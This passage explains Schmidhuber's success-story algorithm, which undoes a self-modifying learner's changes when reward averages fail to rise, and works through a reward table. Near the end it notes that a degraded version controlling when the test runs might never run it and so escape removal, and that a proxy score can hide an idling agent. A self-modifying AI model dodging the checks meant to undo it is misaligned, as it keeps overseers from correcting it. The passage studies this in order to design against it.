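Restoring the first program works only if somebody knows that it is correct. Schmidhuber's *success-story algorithm* needs only a record of when the learner changed itself and how much reward it received. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) requires the average reward since the first surviving change to be higher than the average over the learner's whole life, the average since the second to be higher still, and so on. If the changes fail this test, the algorithm undoes the latest one and tests the rest again.

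Suppose a learner earns 20 points in its first 40 steps and then changes its policy. It earns 27 points in the next 30 steps, changes its policy again, and earns 15 points in the 30 steps after that.

| Period | Points | Steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 62 | 100 | 0.62 |
| Since the change at step 40 | 42 | 60 | 0.70 |
| Since the change at step 70 | 15 | 30 | 0.50 |

The last average is lower than the one before it, so the algorithm undoes the change at step 70. It keeps the change at step 40 because 0.70 is higher than 0.62.

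The success-story algorithm measures each change over the whole period since it was made, not just over a short trial. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) used it for this reason in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, since a change may be useful mainly because it prepares the way for later ones. According to *Goedel Machines*, learners that improved only by modifying themselves under this algorithm solved a complex task in which they could not see everything relevant. But the algorithm relies on observed rewards, so luck or a shift in the environment can lead it to keep a useless change or undo a good one.

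The algorithm would catch the agent that works for 66 steps and then idles. By step 100, the agent has averaged a reward of 0.66 per step, and the later a version change, the lower the average reward since then. The algorithm would therefore undo every change and restore the first version. It would not catch the program with six tasks if the reward were the measured score, because that score rises from 0 to 3 and every change seems to speed up progress.

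In Schmidhuber's design, the learner's policy also decides when to run the test, because some changes take a long time to show a benefit and testing them too early would undo them. But a version that idles might never run the test that would remove it. A designer could prevent this by setting a deadline for each test that the learner cannot change.
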